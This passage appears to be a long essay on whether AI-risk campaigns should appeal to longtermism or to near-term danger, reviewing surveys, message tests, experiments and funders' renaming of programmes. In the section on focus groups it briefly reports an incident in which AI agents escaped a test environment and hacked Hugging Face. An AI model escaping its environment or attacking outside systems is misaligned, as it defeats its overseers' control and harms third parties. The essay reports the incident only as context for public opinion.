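The first row shows an oddity in the 97% result. Bostrom notes that the probability of everybody dying could also represent the expected share of the population that dies. The calculation therefore treats a 97% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people. A reader called the second option monstrous, but pointed out that anyone with even a slight concern for future generations should still prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people differently from letting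 technology advance, and that many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

Refuges probably matter less for AI than for pandemics, because a refuge can keep out a virus, but a hostile superintelligence might find the refuge and break in. A longtermist might still want some refuges in case an AI disaster took a different form.

Several of the other differences become smaller if people live for 1,400 years. Someone who hopes to be alive in the year 3000 has a selfish reason to want AI controlled for centuries and to worry about a dictatorship that would still be in power then. The prospect of such a long life makes a fast launch attractive to existing people, but it also gives them a stake in much of what longtermists want to protect. It still gives them no reason to care about the people who come after them.

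The possibility of vast suffering could also divide longtermists from one another. AI systems might create enormous numbers of conscious minds and treat them badly, which someone who puts preventing suffering first could consider worse than extinction. One of Bostrom's readers with this outlook was pessimistic about how civilisation would manage without superintelligence. The reader thought this pessimism made launching superintelligence even less appealing, although it might seem a reason to take the risk.

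## How people respond to the words longtermism, existential risk and catastrophic risk

The message tests that MacAskill cited in 2022 came from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys the public for effective altruist groups. He reported that three messages had done best with the educated public:

- The pandemic showed how devastating unforeseen events can be, so we must also prepare for other threats to humanity's long-term future.
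- The risk in any one year may be small, but your children or grandchildren are uncomfortably likely to face a disaster.
- We should ensure a good future for our children's children, and for their children too.

Rethink Priorities also tested names for the dangers. "Global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did a fair amount better than "existential risk". When people rated about ten risks by how much the government should prepare for them, AI came last, though MacAskill didn't think this showed much.

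A reader disputed MacAskill's conclusion that the public liked longtermism and existential risk about equally. The reader thought the first two messages were much more about risk than about longtermism, and suspected that even the third owed much of its appeal to the words "ensure a good future". On this interpretation, the public preferred the talk of risk. The reader seems right about the first two messages. But none of the three appeals to concern about the year 30,000 or to listeners' own risk of dying soon, so they don't test either of the pitches Alexander compared.

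The reader had also looked for the results and couldn't find them. Manifund's *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, a funding proposal for public tests, reports that more than 80% of the Rethink Priorities survey team's projects were private commissions. Many organisations had some use for such tests, but none had enough use for them to pay the full cost alone. One donor worried that people would treat the results as more conclusive than they were. Open Philanthropy then covered the rest of the cost.

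### The word and the idea

Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies in November 2024. In one, about 2,100 US adults rated terms connected with effective altruism on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". A third of the participants saw only the terms, a third saw only short descriptions, and a third saw both. As a baseline, the list included "positive action", a vague phrase that few people would object to.

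Among people who saw only the terms, "global catastrophic risk reduction" did nearly as well as "effective giving". "Existential security" did rather poorly, and "longtermism" did particularly badly.

Most of these people had probably never come across the word "longtermism". Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2025), in *Wave 2 of Pulse*, found that 5% of US adults claimed to have heard of it, while 8% claimed to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a phrase Rethink Priorities had made up. About as many people claimed to recognise MacAskill's name as claimed to recognise an invented person's. People were therefore mostly reacting to an unfamiliar word, and Torres's articles and the collapse of FTX can't explain much of the low rating.

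Most of the other unfamiliar terms did better with a description, because fewer people stayed neutral once they knew what a term meant. Longtermism still did worse than everything else when it was described. When people chose their favourite and least favourite items, they chose longtermism as their least favourite more often than any other item, and as their favourite less often than any other.

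The description said that improving the long-term future, perhaps "hundreds or thousands of years away", is one of today's main moral priorities. This is weak longtermism, the version MacAskill preferred to promote, so choosing the weaker view doesn't avoid the problem.

But the comparison was uneven, because Rethink Priorities described longtermism as a view and catastrophic risk reduction as a field that tries to prevent things like pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. Someone can approve of preventing a nuclear war without accepting any moral theory. Moss, who managed the survey team, suggested several other explanations. People may dislike a word ending in "-ism" because it sounds like an ideology, or an abstract description that mentions such distant times. They may also care mainly about the near-term effects of preventing a catastrophe, which is what Alexander would have expected.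 The study can't separate these explanations.

"Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" had identical descriptions, so any difference in how people responded to them had to come from the name. Rethink Priorities singled out "global catastrophic risk reduction" as well liked, which fits the result MacAskill reported. The shared description mentioned "dangerous technological developments" but not AI, so people who liked it may not have been thinking of AI.

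### Longtermism against AI safety

In another of the pilot studies, about 1,200 UK adults rated broad ideas alongside specific causes, all with descriptions. The table gives average ratings for four of the seven items. The last column gives the "probability of superiority", the estimated chance that a person would rate AI safety above the other item.

| Item | Average rating (1–7) | Chance of rating AI safety higher |
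|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

A probability of superiority of 50% means that neither item has an advantage, as Elsey and Moss (2024), in *Pulse 2024*, explain. On the usual definition, ties count as half. If 62% of people rated AI safety higher, 32% rated the two equally and 6% preferred longtermism, the figure would be

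62% + ½ × 32% = 78%.

Those three percentages are invented, but they show that 78% needn't mean that nearly four in five people gave AI safety the higher rating. Nor does it mean that they dislike longtermism, whose average rating of 4.75 is above the midpoint of 4. British adults were mildly favourable to longtermism, but they liked everything else on the list considerably more.

Pandemic preparedness did about as well as AI safety, while effective altruism and climate change action did about as well as effective giving. People also said which topic they most wanted to learn about. Catastrophic risk reduction came first, with AI safety close behind and longtermism last. Pandemic preparedness did poorly on this question, perhaps because people felt after COVID-19 that they knew enough about it.

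Rethink Priorities suggested that promoting AI safety and pandemic preparedness directly, or as part of reducing catastrophic risk, might be better than promoting them through longtermism. The result supports this for first impressions. It is much weaker evidence about the near-term catastrophe argument, because the description of AI safety was "ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation". That description doesn't mention deaths or give any other reason for the work, and few people would object to making something safe.

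The results surprised forecasters. Before publishing them, Moss set up six questions on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions, and the favourite lost in four. In *Would UK respondents like “effective giving” or “AI safety” more?*, traders gave effective giving a 72% chance of winning. One trader thought the AI safety description sounded like "pumping more money into AI" and expected people to dislike it. The forecasters' mistakes support MacAskill's warning that it is easy to misjudge how people will respond to a message, although they correctly expected "existential risk reduction" to beat "longtermism".

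### A sentence about extinction

The remaining pilot study came closer to testing the near-term argument. For each of eight causes, about 1,400 US adults said how much they would like a movement that promoted giving resources to it. About half saw a moderate description of any given cause, and half saw a more controversial one. The moderate description of AI risk was the sentence about research and regulation. The controversial one described work to prevent possible threats from advanced AI, "which could threaten the extinction of humanity".

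The controversial descriptions were generally less popular, but the size of the drop varied by cause. Support fell sharply for farmed animals and for digital sentience (the welfare of AI systems that might be conscious). It did not appear to fall for climate change or pandemics, even though the controversial description of pandemics warned of "the destruction of humanity". Rethink Priorities put AI in neither group, so mentioning extinction probably reduced support for work on AI somewhat but not greatly.

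Even that effect may not have come from the word "extinction", because the controversial description also left out research and regulation, which people may have liked because they sounded practical. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that finding out what people objected to would take larger studies with more wordings. One sentence is also a poor test of a warning that people usually hear at greater length. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation.

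### Whether the ranking would hold elsewhere

Rethink Priorities called these studies pilots and asked readers not to change their minds too much because of them. The samples were large enough to detect only fairly big differences. Longtermism was far enough behind that this matters little, but the 0.05-point gap between AI safety and catastrophic risk reduction is too small to treat as a real difference.

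A bigger concern is that each person in the UK study rated every item, so people were probably comparing them. Someone who has just read about preventing pandemics may find longtermism vaguer than they would have if they had read about it alone. Real audiences usually hear one pitch at a time. Moss said that to estimate how many people each name would attract, researchers would have to show each person only one name.

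Liking an idea also doesn't mean someone will act on it. The closest the pilots came to measuring action was asking whether people wanted to learn more. In later work, Rethink Priorities planned to measure outcomes such as willingness to join a mailing list.

The samples represented the general public, so they are a better guide for a campaign than for a university group. In both countries, younger people responded somewhat better to longtermism than older people did, though still not well. A recruiter who mostly meets students might therefore see a smaller gap.

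Larger surveys have since measured views on causes, but not on longtermism. Rethink Priorities questioned about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025 for Pulse, its regular survey of attitudes to charity. Half rated the importance of ten causes, and the other half said how far they supported donations to each, on a scale from −3 to +3. AI risk and nuclear weapons tied for the least support for donations, at 1.1, while cancer research scored 2.4. The ratings had hardly changed since the previous year's survey of 4,890 people, in which the 40% who were asked about importance placed both AI risk and existential risk in the bottom half of the causes.

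Several differences between the surveys could explain why AI safety came top in Britain and AI risk came joint last in America. The British list didn't include cancer research or mental health, which Americans rated highest. The British survey also asked about "safety", which people want, rather than "risk", which they fear. And people may approve of AI safety as a cause but see no reason to give money to it, as seems to be true of nuclear weapons, which Americans rated among the most important causes. AI risk did have the advantage of being less partisan than climate change. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* report on the 2024 survey found that Republicans and Democrats rated AI risk about equally, whereas their average importance ratings for climate change were 5.8 and 8.7 out of 10.

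*Framing EA* (Moss 2025) tested slogans for effective altruism on 1,453 US adults, who responded less well to those containing "doing good better". A second survey of 1,006 people changed only that phrase, and respondents again clearly preferred "doing the most good". A few words can therefore make a considerable difference to responses even when the idea stays almost the same. The longtermism result should be treated with caution for this reason, since Rethink Priorities tested only one description of longtermism.

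In the discussion, forum user David Manheim questioned whether short-term approval was the right thing to optimise, and thought "the most good" was a worse goal, however popular it might be. Moss agreed that accuracy and lasting engagement also matter, but said they often don't conflict with appeal, because a slogan on a website mainly affects whether somebody reads on, and organisations can choose among equally accurate slogans.

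This answer works well for slogans, but less well for a longtermist choosing between "longtermism" and "catastrophic risk". Longtermism is a moral view and catastrophic risk is a set of dangers, so listeners can learn what the speaker fundamentally cares about only from the first term. Rethink Priorities had itself said in 2024 that advocates shouldn't use tests like these to disguise their true beliefs.

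### Liking a label and accepting an argument

People who dislike the word "longtermism" may still agree with much of what longtermists believe. *Responsibility to future generations* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) analysed surveys of 109,513 people in 34 European countries from 2009 to 2011. In most countries, more than 70% agreed that we need reforms to benefit future generations, even if the reforms require some sacrifices now. Latvia, at 48%, was the only country without a majority. Agreement was almost unrelated to whether people were on the left or the right.

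Agreeing with such a statement requires no actual sacrifice, though, and the statement leaves out how large the sacrifices would be and which generations would benefit. Many people were probably thinking of their grandchildren. People are less enthusiastic when asked about the very distant future. On one scale of agreement with longtermist ideas, which runs from 0 to 100, just under 25% of people score 75 or more for both near and distant generations.

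Arguments can raise those scores. In Syropoulos, Law and Young's *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (2024), some participants watched the first ten minutes of a lecture by MacAskill, others read four pages of *What We Owe the Future*, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then answered questions about people living between 1,000 and a million years from now. One statement they rated was almost the same as the description of longtermism that scored so low in Rethink Priorities' tests.

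The first experiment had 1,033 participants and the second had 969. In the second, those who had read the book also wrote a short reflection on it. One participant chosen at random would receive $10, and everyone decided how much of it they would give to the Long-Term Future Fund if they won. The table shows the effects relative to the control group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Lecture | Book |
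|---|---|---|
| Longtermist beliefs, first experiment | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Support for legal reform to protect future people, first experiment | 0.30 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Longtermist beliefs, second experiment | 0.21 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Donation to the Long-Term Future Fund, second experiment | 0.19 | 0.21 |

These effects are modest. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.43 means that a random person who watched the lecture has about a 62% chance of scoring higher than a random person who didn't. With an effect of 0.2, the chance is about 56%. In a third experiment, with 844 people, the lecture again raised longtermist beliefs.

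The lecture affected beliefs in all three experiments, which is fairly good evidence that some people accept longtermist arguments when they hear them properly. An argument can persuade people even if its label does badly in a survey. But the label can also determine whether people listen to the argument at all, and the participants in these experiments were paid to listen. The researchers measured the effects immediately afterwards, when participants could still remember the lecture and perhaps guess what the researchers hoped to find.

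In the first two experiments, Syropoulos and colleagues compared the lecture and the book only with a questionnaire that made no argument. An experiment would help someone choose between the two reasons for working on AI risk only if it compared a ten-minute lecture about future generations with a ten-minute lecture about the chance that AI will kill the people watching.

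## Whether warnings of extinction raise concern and support for action

A longtermist warning about AI depends on listeners seeing the loss of humanity's future as far worse than the deaths extinction would cause. Parfit expected most people not to see it that way, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*.

Researchers gave 1,251 people in Britain a version of Parfit's three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then judged whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Only 23% of the control group chose the latter, which counted as seeing extinction as "uniquely bad".

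Other groups read altered versions. The researchers also repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows the share of each group that found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
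| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and extremely happy future | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the control group were statistically significant except the American result for sterility. Schubert and colleagues concluded that when a disaster kills people, others focus on the victims and tend not to think about the long run unless somebody mentions it. Most people therefore start much closer to the near-term reason than to the longtermist one.

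Reading a few sentences about the long run roughly doubled the share of people who agreed with Parfit, so many people can see the longtermist point when someone makes it. But a clear majority agreed only when they read that the future would have no wars, crime or sadness, which few longtermists would promise.

Schubert and colleagues also questioned 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 in the control group who gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder. The sample is tiny, but the gap between these respondents and the public is so large that advocates should be wary of predicting the public's reaction from their own.

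People can strongly want to prevent extinction without thinking it far worse than a disaster that kills most people. In a separate study of 183 Americans, participants rated the need to prevent extinction at 6 out of 7 on average. The near-term argument requires only that people strongly want to prevent it.

### Whether people believe the warning

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults about AI. It estimated that 9% of US adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought the same of the next 50 years. A YouGov poll shortly before, which set no time limit, found that 44% thought it somewhat or very likely. Such figures depend heavily on how the question is asked, and the time frame matters for an argument about people alive today.

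Respondents who believed in the danger didn't necessarily worry about it. Fewer than 10% of respondents worried a lot about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and 72% worried little or not at all. Worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good overall than with expecting extinction. Even so, 51% supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed it, while 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI.

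After the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction that May, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The organisation then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons of the 31% who disagreed this time:

- 36% said that other problems mattered more, and many of them named climate change.
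- 23% didn't believe that AI would cause extinction.
- 22% said that AI wasn't a threat yet.
- 9% thought that people would stay in control of it.

Some people gave more than one reason. The first objection arose because the statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and some people who objected to that comparison may still have wanted action on AI. One person doubted the danger because Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. That was a more natural reason to give in 2023 than it is now.

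The common objections to the statement were about facts and priorities. This fits Yglesias's view that the dispute is over whether the danger is real, but the statement didn't mention future generations, so people had little occasion to object to longtermism.

People also think of AI less readily than of older dangers. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. About 9% mentioned AI, while 58% mentioned climate change and 42% mentioned nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. In an earlier YouGov poll that offered a list including AI, 17% chose it. Some people may find the danger plausible only when somebody suggests it, or worry about looking silly if they raise it themselves.

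More recent polls show strong support for regulation, but accounts of them conflict on whether fear has fallen. The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites it among polls in which concern about losing control of AI held steady at around 60%. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 LessWrong post, cites Seismic for a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. Both could be right only if they refer to different questions, so neither is good evidence of a trend.

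In June 2026, 56% of 1,007 likely US voters told the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, that they were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch sounds sensible, and respondents gave up nothing by supporting it, so the 86% figure is weak evidence of how hard anyone would fight for one.

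### Whether an explanation changes their minds

Several small studies suggest that explaining the danger raises concern, at least for a while. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans each read one of four texts about catastrophic risk, which took about three minutes. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned, and about as many were more supportive of regulation.

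Wilson asked participants how the text had changed their views instead of measuring their views before and after, and no control group read an unrelated text. Participants could easily guess the answer he hoped for, and 20 of them were his friends and relatives. A story about gradually losing control of AI did best and an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals did worst, but the differences between texts could easily have been due to chance.

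*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives better evidence on the first point. At Harvard in March, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them.

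People who choose to attend such an event aren't typical, and 93% of attendees agreed beforehand that the risk should be a global priority. The pattern among newcomers is still encouraging for anyone who makes the near-term argument, because the book makes the same argument. Hoes and Gilardi found a small effect in the same direction in much larger randomised experiments.

Events may persuade people more than arguments do. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to show their reactions to a script as they heard it. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

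Before the second round, details emerged about an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident, which most participants hadn't heard about. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), catastrophic risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real, and many participants were horrified.

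The firm also changed other parts of the script, including an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole result. But the result makes sense given what people said in 2023. A real case of AI systems escaping control is a much better answer than a forecast to the objection that AI isn't a threat yet.

Engagious also found in the first round that participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Like the 2023 poll, in which support for regulation far exceeded belief in extinction, this suggests that campaigners can win approval for many safety measures without convincing anyone that AI might kill them. They may still need to convince people of that danger to win support for measures that require large sacrifices, such as stopping development for years.

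### Whether they put it ahead of other problems

In one survey from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), about 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risks of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In another, 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

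People ranked preventing extinction low even though they thought extinction was possible. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median respondent in a survey of 143 people in China put it at 15%. But the median American said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority, and the median respondent in China said 40%. The questions, asked between 2022 and 2024, covered extinction from any cause.

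Most people seem to agree that extinction deserves more attention than it gets. The median American in the first survey wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on preventing it, and thought it spent 2%. Yet roughly three-quarters of respondents already put the chance of extinction at 1% or more, and most still wouldn't make preventing it the top priority, which is a problem for any pitch that relies on Nanda's 1%.

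Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing this. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half were first asked how likely it would have to be that everyone in a city of one million would die before preventing those deaths became the top priority. Thinking about the city lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not significantly change how people chose between preventing extinction and addressing issues such as healthcare and education.

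In the other experiment, with 568 people, some took a 10 to 15 minute course in expected value, with examples such as a volcanic eruption. Most could do the calculations afterwards, but the priorities of those who took the course were almost identical to those of people who hadn't. The course lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

The second result matters more for longtermists, because their case usually relies on expected value. Participants may have failed to apply the lesson to extinction, or their priorities may rest on something else, such as a feeling that people who are suffering now should come first. Neither experiment gave participants an argument that AI was dangerous, so the results don't show whether people would rank the problem higher if they came to believe that AI might soon kill them.

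### Whether they would do anything about it

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

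Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, while those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and even among 18 to 24-year-olds it came only fourth. The messages about children were the most consistent, with little difference between the best and the worst.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, measures relative appeal. A message that people choose as best and worst equally often scores zero, and one they choose more often as worst scores below zero. Some message has to come last, even if every message would move people to act. The scores therefore aren't effect sizes in the usual sense. Everyone in the study saw messages, and no one had the chance to sign anything, so the scores can't show whether a warning about extinction raises concern, lowers it or has no effect.

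Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain a large gap between two of them. The choice of messages is a bigger concern, because three sentences about extinction can't represent every way of talking about it. A single message can also change the result for a whole theme, as the mental health average rose to about zero without one line about an AI therapist.

The paper offers three psychological explanations for why extinction does badly:

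1. People defend themselves against reminders of their own death by dismissing or avoiding them.
2. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself very quickly feels unrealistic.
3. They engage more with things that they can relate to their own experience, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms operate in the case of AI. If people shut out thoughts of their own death, "AI could kill you" should be less effective than a message about future generations, but if they respond to what affects them personally, it should be more effective. The paper attributes the failure to diffuse, long-term threats with no immediate personal stakes. That description fits concern about the year 30,000 much better than it fits a 23-year-old's concern about his own chance of dying from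 AI.

Nuclear war is a counterexample, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* changed public opinion by showing viewers how they could die. The authors reply that viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, incidents like the one at Hugging Face could gradually make warnings about AI more persuasive in the same way.

All four authors work for organisations with an interest in the subject. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that works on AI policy. They describe extinction as a real danger and say that warnings of it moved them to act. They hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to safety testing, audits and liability laws that also reduce catastrophic risk, but concede that such campaigns might instead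 lead to measures like age limits on chatbots.

A larger experiment in Britain had a similar result. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to receive material about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index and jobs scored 58, while extinction scored lowest, at 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

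Random assignment and a real petition make this stronger evidence than the American test. But the post reports only the overall petition figure, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often. An index score of 14 also doesn't mean that extinction moved only a seventh as many people as environmental harm. The lab planned eight groups in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. With about 430 people in each, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more between two groups' signing rates.

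The lab's work also shows that concern is a poor guide to action. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern in the lab's research, and concludes that warfare is the most likely cause of protest. But people were most willing to act on environmental harm, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Many warnings about extinction present it as a technical accident, which can frighten people without giving them anyone in particular to be angry with.

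### An experiment that would compare the two reasons

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares a longtermist argument about AI with a near-term one. Schubert and colleagues came close by adding a reminder about the long run, but they didn't mention AI or ask anyone to act. Syropoulos and colleagues used a longtermist lecture but no near-term one. Social Change Lab compared extinction with other harms, as did Trippenbach and colleagues, but Alexander and MacAskill disagreed about a different choice.

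A better experiment would give all participants outside a control group the same account of how AI might kill everyone and how likely experts think that is, and would vary only the reason given for caring about it.

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Control | An equally long text about AI with no warning |
| Facts only | The account of the danger, followed by neutral background |
| Near-term | The account, then the point that they and the people they love could die |
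| Longtermist | The account, then the point that all future generations would be lost |
| Both | The account, then shorter versions of both points |

Several people, ideally ones who believe the reason given, should write versions of each text so that the result doesn't depend on one clumsy sentence. Participants would estimate the chance of catastrophe, rank AI among other problems, and then be offered a real action to take, such as signing a petition or donating part of their payment. The researchers should contact them again a month later, since an effect that disappears by then is of little use to a campaign.

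The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 25% of people sign the petition after reading one argument and 30% after reading the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 people,

or 6,250 across five groups. Social Change Lab budgeted roughly $4 to $8 per participant, so recruiting them would cost between about $25,000 and $50,000, a tiny fraction of what philanthropists spend on AI safety.

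The same experiment could test two claims from the earlier dispute. If the researchers recorded each participant's estimate of the danger in an earlier survey, they could check whether the longtermist text works better on people who put it below 1%. They could also test MacAskill's prediction that some people recruited through fear for their own lives would come to favour faster AI. After the other questions, participants could read that advanced AI might also cure ageing, then say how long they would delay the technology to make it safer. If MacAskill is right, the near-term group should choose shorter delays than the longtermist group.

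A survey of the public would still provide little evidence about recruitment, because hardly anyone changes career after reading one page. Organisers of introductory courses could study recruitment by randomly choosing which reason for working on AI risk each new group hears first, then counting how many members are working on it a year or two later.

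## How funders and recruiters changed their pitch

Funders and recruiters changed their wording without waiting for an experiment to test whether the new wording worked better. In the discussion under *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moss wrote that he knew of no study that directly tested this. He added that when Rethink Priorities had tested messages for organisations, the results were often surprising.

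The table lists the main changes. Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, Longview Philanthropy advises large donors, and EA Funds pools donations of all sizes.

| Date | Organisation | Old name or wording | New name or wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Near-termist | Global Health and Wellbeing |
| May–September 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Longtermism | Global Catastrophic Risks |
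| By November 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building |
| By November 2023 | Giving What We Can | Creating a better future | Reducing global catastrophic risks |
| By November 2023 | Longview Philanthropy | Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund |
| October 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Navigating Transformative AI |
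| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving |
| August 2026 | EA Funds | Long-Term Future Fund | Transformative AI Fund (a replacement) |

### How funders described their work before

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 to improve "humanity's long-term prospects". It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle spend up to $1 billion, according to its *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022). MacAskill was one of its four staff.

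The fund's interests included AI, engineered diseases, better institutions, relations between great powers and economic growth. One reader was surprised to see economic growth on the list, because effective altruists usually preferred to work on specific existential risks. The fund answered that it was more interested in neglected risks such as AI, but that its ideas about growth were good from a longtermist point of view. A few weeks later Alexander named faster growth as one of the rare causes that only a longtermist would have special reason to fund. Here the longtermist wording described a real difference in what the fund would support.

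The Long-Term Future Fund was older and narrower. According to EA Funds' *Long-Term Future Fund* page in December 2020, it aimed to influence "the long-term trajectory of civilization" through grants that address global catastrophic risks, especially AI and pandemics. It also aimed to spread longtermist ideas. The Longtermism Fund had the same two aims. In August 2023, Giving What We Can reported grants including $110,000 for research at Harvard on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. A donor with no interest in future generations could have funded that research, but would have had little reason to fund the spread of longtermism.

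### "Longtermism" becomes "Global Catastrophic Risks"

Open Philanthropy stopped calling its work on health and animal welfare "near-termist" in 2021, two years before it stopped calling the rest of its grants "longtermist". It explained that "near-termist" wrongly suggested a lack of concern for future generations. The new name, "Global Health and Wellbeing", described what the work was trying to achieve.

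The second change came between May and September 2023, when Open Philanthropy renamed its Longtermism team the Global Catastrophic Risks team. On 10 May, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) still used the term "Longtermism portfolio". On 26 September, Open Philanthropy advertised new roles on the Global Catastrophic Risks team, and its hiring page described the team as "formerly known as the Longtermism team".

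Open Philanthropy's reason was nearly the opposite of the earlier one. It said the name "Longtermism" suggested that the risks mattered only in the long term, whereas it thought they "could threaten the lives of many people in the near future". It also said the new name paired better with "Global Health and Wellbeing".

That belief was sincere, as far as anyone can tell, but it doesn't explain why the change came in 2023. Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy had put transformative AI within most people's lifetimes in 2020, so the organisation could have renamed both halves in 2021. Then, in November 2022, ChatGPT came out and FTX collapsed. In 2024, Berger wrote in Open Philanthropy's annual review that rapid advances had led him to expect more transformative outcomes from AI, although some of his colleagues had expected such breakthroughs all along. He also wanted a little more independence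 from effective altruism, "a community and brand that we can't — and don't want to — control". He didn't connect that wish with the new name, but it would have been a reason to welcome one. Because ChatGPT's release and FTX's collapse happened in the same month, we can't tell from the date of the renaming which mattered more.

Open Philanthropy also changed the question it asked about its grants. In 2021, its longtermist team asked roughly how much a grant raised the probability of "a very long-lasting, positive future". Open Philanthropy later asked how much a grant reduced the chance of a catastrophe that endangers billions of people. Under the later question, preventing a disaster from which humanity would fully recover counts for much more, and improving the values of a civilisation that would survive anyway no longer counts. Open Philanthropy offered both questions as loose summaries,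 though, so grantmakers may have kept using much the same judgement as before.

### Whether the grants changed

Most of the early growth in grants came before the 2023 renaming. Open Philanthropy's giving for catastrophic risks rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 but hardly rose in 2023, when the organization put more effort into hiring. It then planned to roughly double this spending over the next few years if it could find good enough projects. It set aside about $1 billion for catastrophic risks in 2026, more than the roughly $650 million it gave to all causes in 2022.

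Open Philanthropy spent more because it expected extra money to achieve more, and the label had little to do with it. It had expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually, and when that money disappeared, it cut its forecast of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. On its usual assumption of logarithmic returns, an extra dollar would then achieve more than twice as much. Governments had also begun to take an interest in AI, which made the problem look more tractable.

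The collapse of FTX made Open Philanthropy more cautious in the short run. It paused most new longtermist commitments in November 2022. In January, Karnofsky (2023) announced the end of the pause in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* and still called the grants longtermist. Open Philanthropy had meanwhile promised in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* to keep the same focus areas and spend billions on them over the coming decades. Grants had to meet a higher standard, but Open Philanthropy did not abandon AI or pandemics, or take up new causes to match the new name.

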